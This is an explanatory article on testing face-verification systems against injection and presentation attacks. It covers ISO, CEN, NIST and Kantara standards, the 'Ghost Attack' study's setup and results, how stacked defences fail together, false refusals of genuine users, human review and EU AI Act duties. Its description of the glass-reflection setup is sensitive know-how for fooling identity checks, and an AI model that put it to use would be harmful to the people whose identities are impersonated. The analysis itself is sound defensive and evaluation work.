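ISO/IEC 30107 covers only presentation attacks, in which an attacker shows something to the sensor, so injection attacks needed separate tests. The European specification CEN/TS 18099 (available through iTeh Standards) provided them in November 2024, for an initial period of three years. It excludes presentation attacks and cryptographic hardware. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* describes the joint group of biometrics and cybersecurity experts that ISO convened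 to write an international version.

Under the ISO draft, which builds on the European specification, a laboratory tries to break the product and rates each successful attack by the time, skill, equipment and access it took, rather than using an acceptance rate. For the middle of three levels, the laboratory uses at least ten types of false sample, at least two injection methods and 25 working days. The product fails if the laboratory can repeat an attack rated at or below the level under test. The laboratory also runs at least 300 genuine transactions, and the product should reject no more than 15 percent of them.

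NIST's requirements, the ISO draft's examples of attacks and the changes in FIDO's revision history don't mention a test for computed perturbations. The ISO draft defines a modified sample broadly enough to include one, so a laboratory could try it. Suppose an expert took three weeks to develop the attack and a proficient attacker could then repeat it within a day, using ordinary equipment, public information and a photograph from the web. Suppose also that access was unlimited and unsupervised. The draft's scale would give 11 points for the development and five for the repetition. The total of 16 falls in the lowest rated band, so the product would fail, but a laboratory that never tried a perturbation could still pass it.

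NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* likewise lists injected deepfake video, and doesn't treat AI as a separate type of threat. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, turns NIST's rules into criteria that an assessor can check. Kantara published the criteria for enrolment in March 2026 and those for logins and the base volume in July, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The new criteria add injection detection to certification. Services certified under the previous revision can wait until their next three-yearly assessment, so a current certificate doesn't prove that anyone has tested for injection.

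### The Ghost Attack

A physical attack shows how hard it is to judge several controls from separate tests. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion, to mix two faces in front of a camera. They claim that it defeats face matching, liveness detection and morph detection at the same time.

In the experiment, a sheet of glass stood at 45 degrees between an iPhone and a laptop that displayed one person's face. An iPad on the table displayed a second face, which the glass reflected into the iPhone's camera. The glass reflected about 9 percent of the iPad's light and let through about 91 percent of the laptop's, so the iPad had to be about ten times as bright for the two faces to contribute equally. This was the strongest setting tested. The attack needs no access to the matcher and no computed pattern.

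The researchers recorded videos for 100 identities and sampled 8,482 frames at varying strengths. The table shows results for five matchers, each with its threshold set to give a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100.

| Matcher | Frames matching the projected person | Frames matching an uninvolved person | Videos with at least one accepted frame | Genuine pairs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.00% | 0.04% | 2% | 14.81% |
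| AdaFace | 5.52% | 0.00% | 22% | 0.00% |
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 0.00% | 27% | 0.00% |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 0.38% | 19% | 3.70% |
| ArcFace | 0.00% | 13.46% | 81% | 0.00% |

The buffalo_l result is the most worrying for a login. About a quarter of the videos contained at least one frame that matched the projected person, so a system that checks frames until one matches would give this attacker many chances. But the threshold is 100 times as lenient as NIST allows.

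ArcFace's 81 percent is weak evidence of impersonation, because nearly all its accepted frames matched someone whose face was in neither display. At this FMR, a picture compared with 98 other people would match about one of them by chance. The paper's headline acceptance rate of 32.75 percent comes from ArcFace at an even looser FMR of one in 20, where only 6.73 percent of frames matched the projected person.

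The liveness results have a more basic problem because the "live" person was a photograph on a laptop screen, which a liveness check should reject. The three detectors passed 90 to 95 percent of frames without the ghost and 79.5 to 94.5 percent with the ghost at full strength. Two of them passed fewer frames once the ghost appeared. The experiment shows that these detectors accept pictures of a screen, but it can't show what they would do with a real person behind the glass. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that human subjects would not change their conclusions.

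Four morph detectors, set to wrongly flag 3 percent of genuine pictures, missed between 16 and 61 percent of the ghost frames. One also missed all the ordinary digital morphs in a comparison test, so some of the failures came from weak detectors. A useful morph must match both people, but at most 0.39 percent of the ghost frames did.

### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

Fitzsimmons and Czajka report the three stages separately and give no figure for frames that passed all of them. The pass rates are 7.26 percent for buffalo_l, 79.8 percent for one of the liveness checks and 50.5 percent for one of the morph detectors. Multiplying them gives 2.9 percent, but if the rates applied to the same frames, the share that passed all three could be anywhere from zero to 7.26 percent.

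Two layers that each stop 95 percent of attacks show why. The share that passes both is

$$P(\text{passes both})=P(\text{passes first})\times P(\text{passes second, given that it passed first})$$

The first layer lets through 500 of 10,000 attacks. If the layers fail independently, the second stops 95 percent of those and 25 attacks succeed, or one in 400. If both layers have the same weakness, the second may stop none of the 500, and one attack in 20 succeeds. If it stops half of them, 250 succeed, ten times as many as if the layers failed independently.

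Layers that examine the same picture can share a weakness. A video of the victim may pass both the liveness check and the matcher because it is clear and high-resolution. Once attackers find a video that passes both, they use it again. Dependence between layers can also help the defender. A brighter ghost should bring the picture closer to the projected person, but it made two of the liveness checks more likely to flag it.

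A test of the whole system counts only attacks that pass every stage. A laboratory does this when it measures the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) on a complete product. Adding a secret key makes the stages more independent than adding another image detector would, because nothing in the image helps an attacker obtain the key.

### What honest users pay

Refusals from a strict threshold add up for regular users. NIST recommends keeping the false non-match rate (FNMR) below 5 percent for logins. At 5 percent, someone who logs in every day would be refused about 18 times a year. At 1 percent, the maximum for enrolment, they would be refused about four times. MagFace resisted the ghost best but refused almost 15 percent of genuine pairs.

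Each control adds to the number of customers wrongly refused. If the matcher wrongly refuses 1 percent of customers, the liveness check 3 percent and the device check 2 percent, and their errors are independent, the system wrongly refuses 5.9 percent in total. A second selfie often fixes a poor match, but a phone that fails attestation will fail every time, so the device check repeatedly refuses the same people, including those with old phones.

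### Human review

Human reviewers can notice things that an embedding misses, such as a man's selfie beside a woman's passport. They should also be able to catch an attack that uses a faint perturbation, because the perturbation changes the score without making the attacker look like the victim. A good morph is harder to catch because it resembles both people.

Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult even for professionals. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else, and they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but experience didn't explain the difference. Temoshok and colleagues require services to train reviewers and assess them every year, but set no minimum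 accuracy.

The ISO draft describes services that send a selfie to an employee only if its score is low. A successful impersonation has a high score, so no employee would see it. If employees also reviewed a random sample of accepted selfies, the service would have some chance of finding such attacks. On a live call, an employee can also ask the applicant to pass a hand in front of their face, which tends to disrupt face-swapping software.

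### Legal duties in the EU

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err ("adversarial examples or model evasion"), data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate.

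These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, after a 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026. The annex lists remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for faces on a watchlist, but that entry excludes any system whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The entry therefore does not cover a bank's face login, even though the documented frauds mostly target such checks.

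Person re-identification is harder to classify. The Act defines biometric data by physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Build and gait fit that definition, but the same embedding may also encode clothing, which doesn't. The software may also link crops without establishing anyone's identity. Annex III doesn't list phishing detection.
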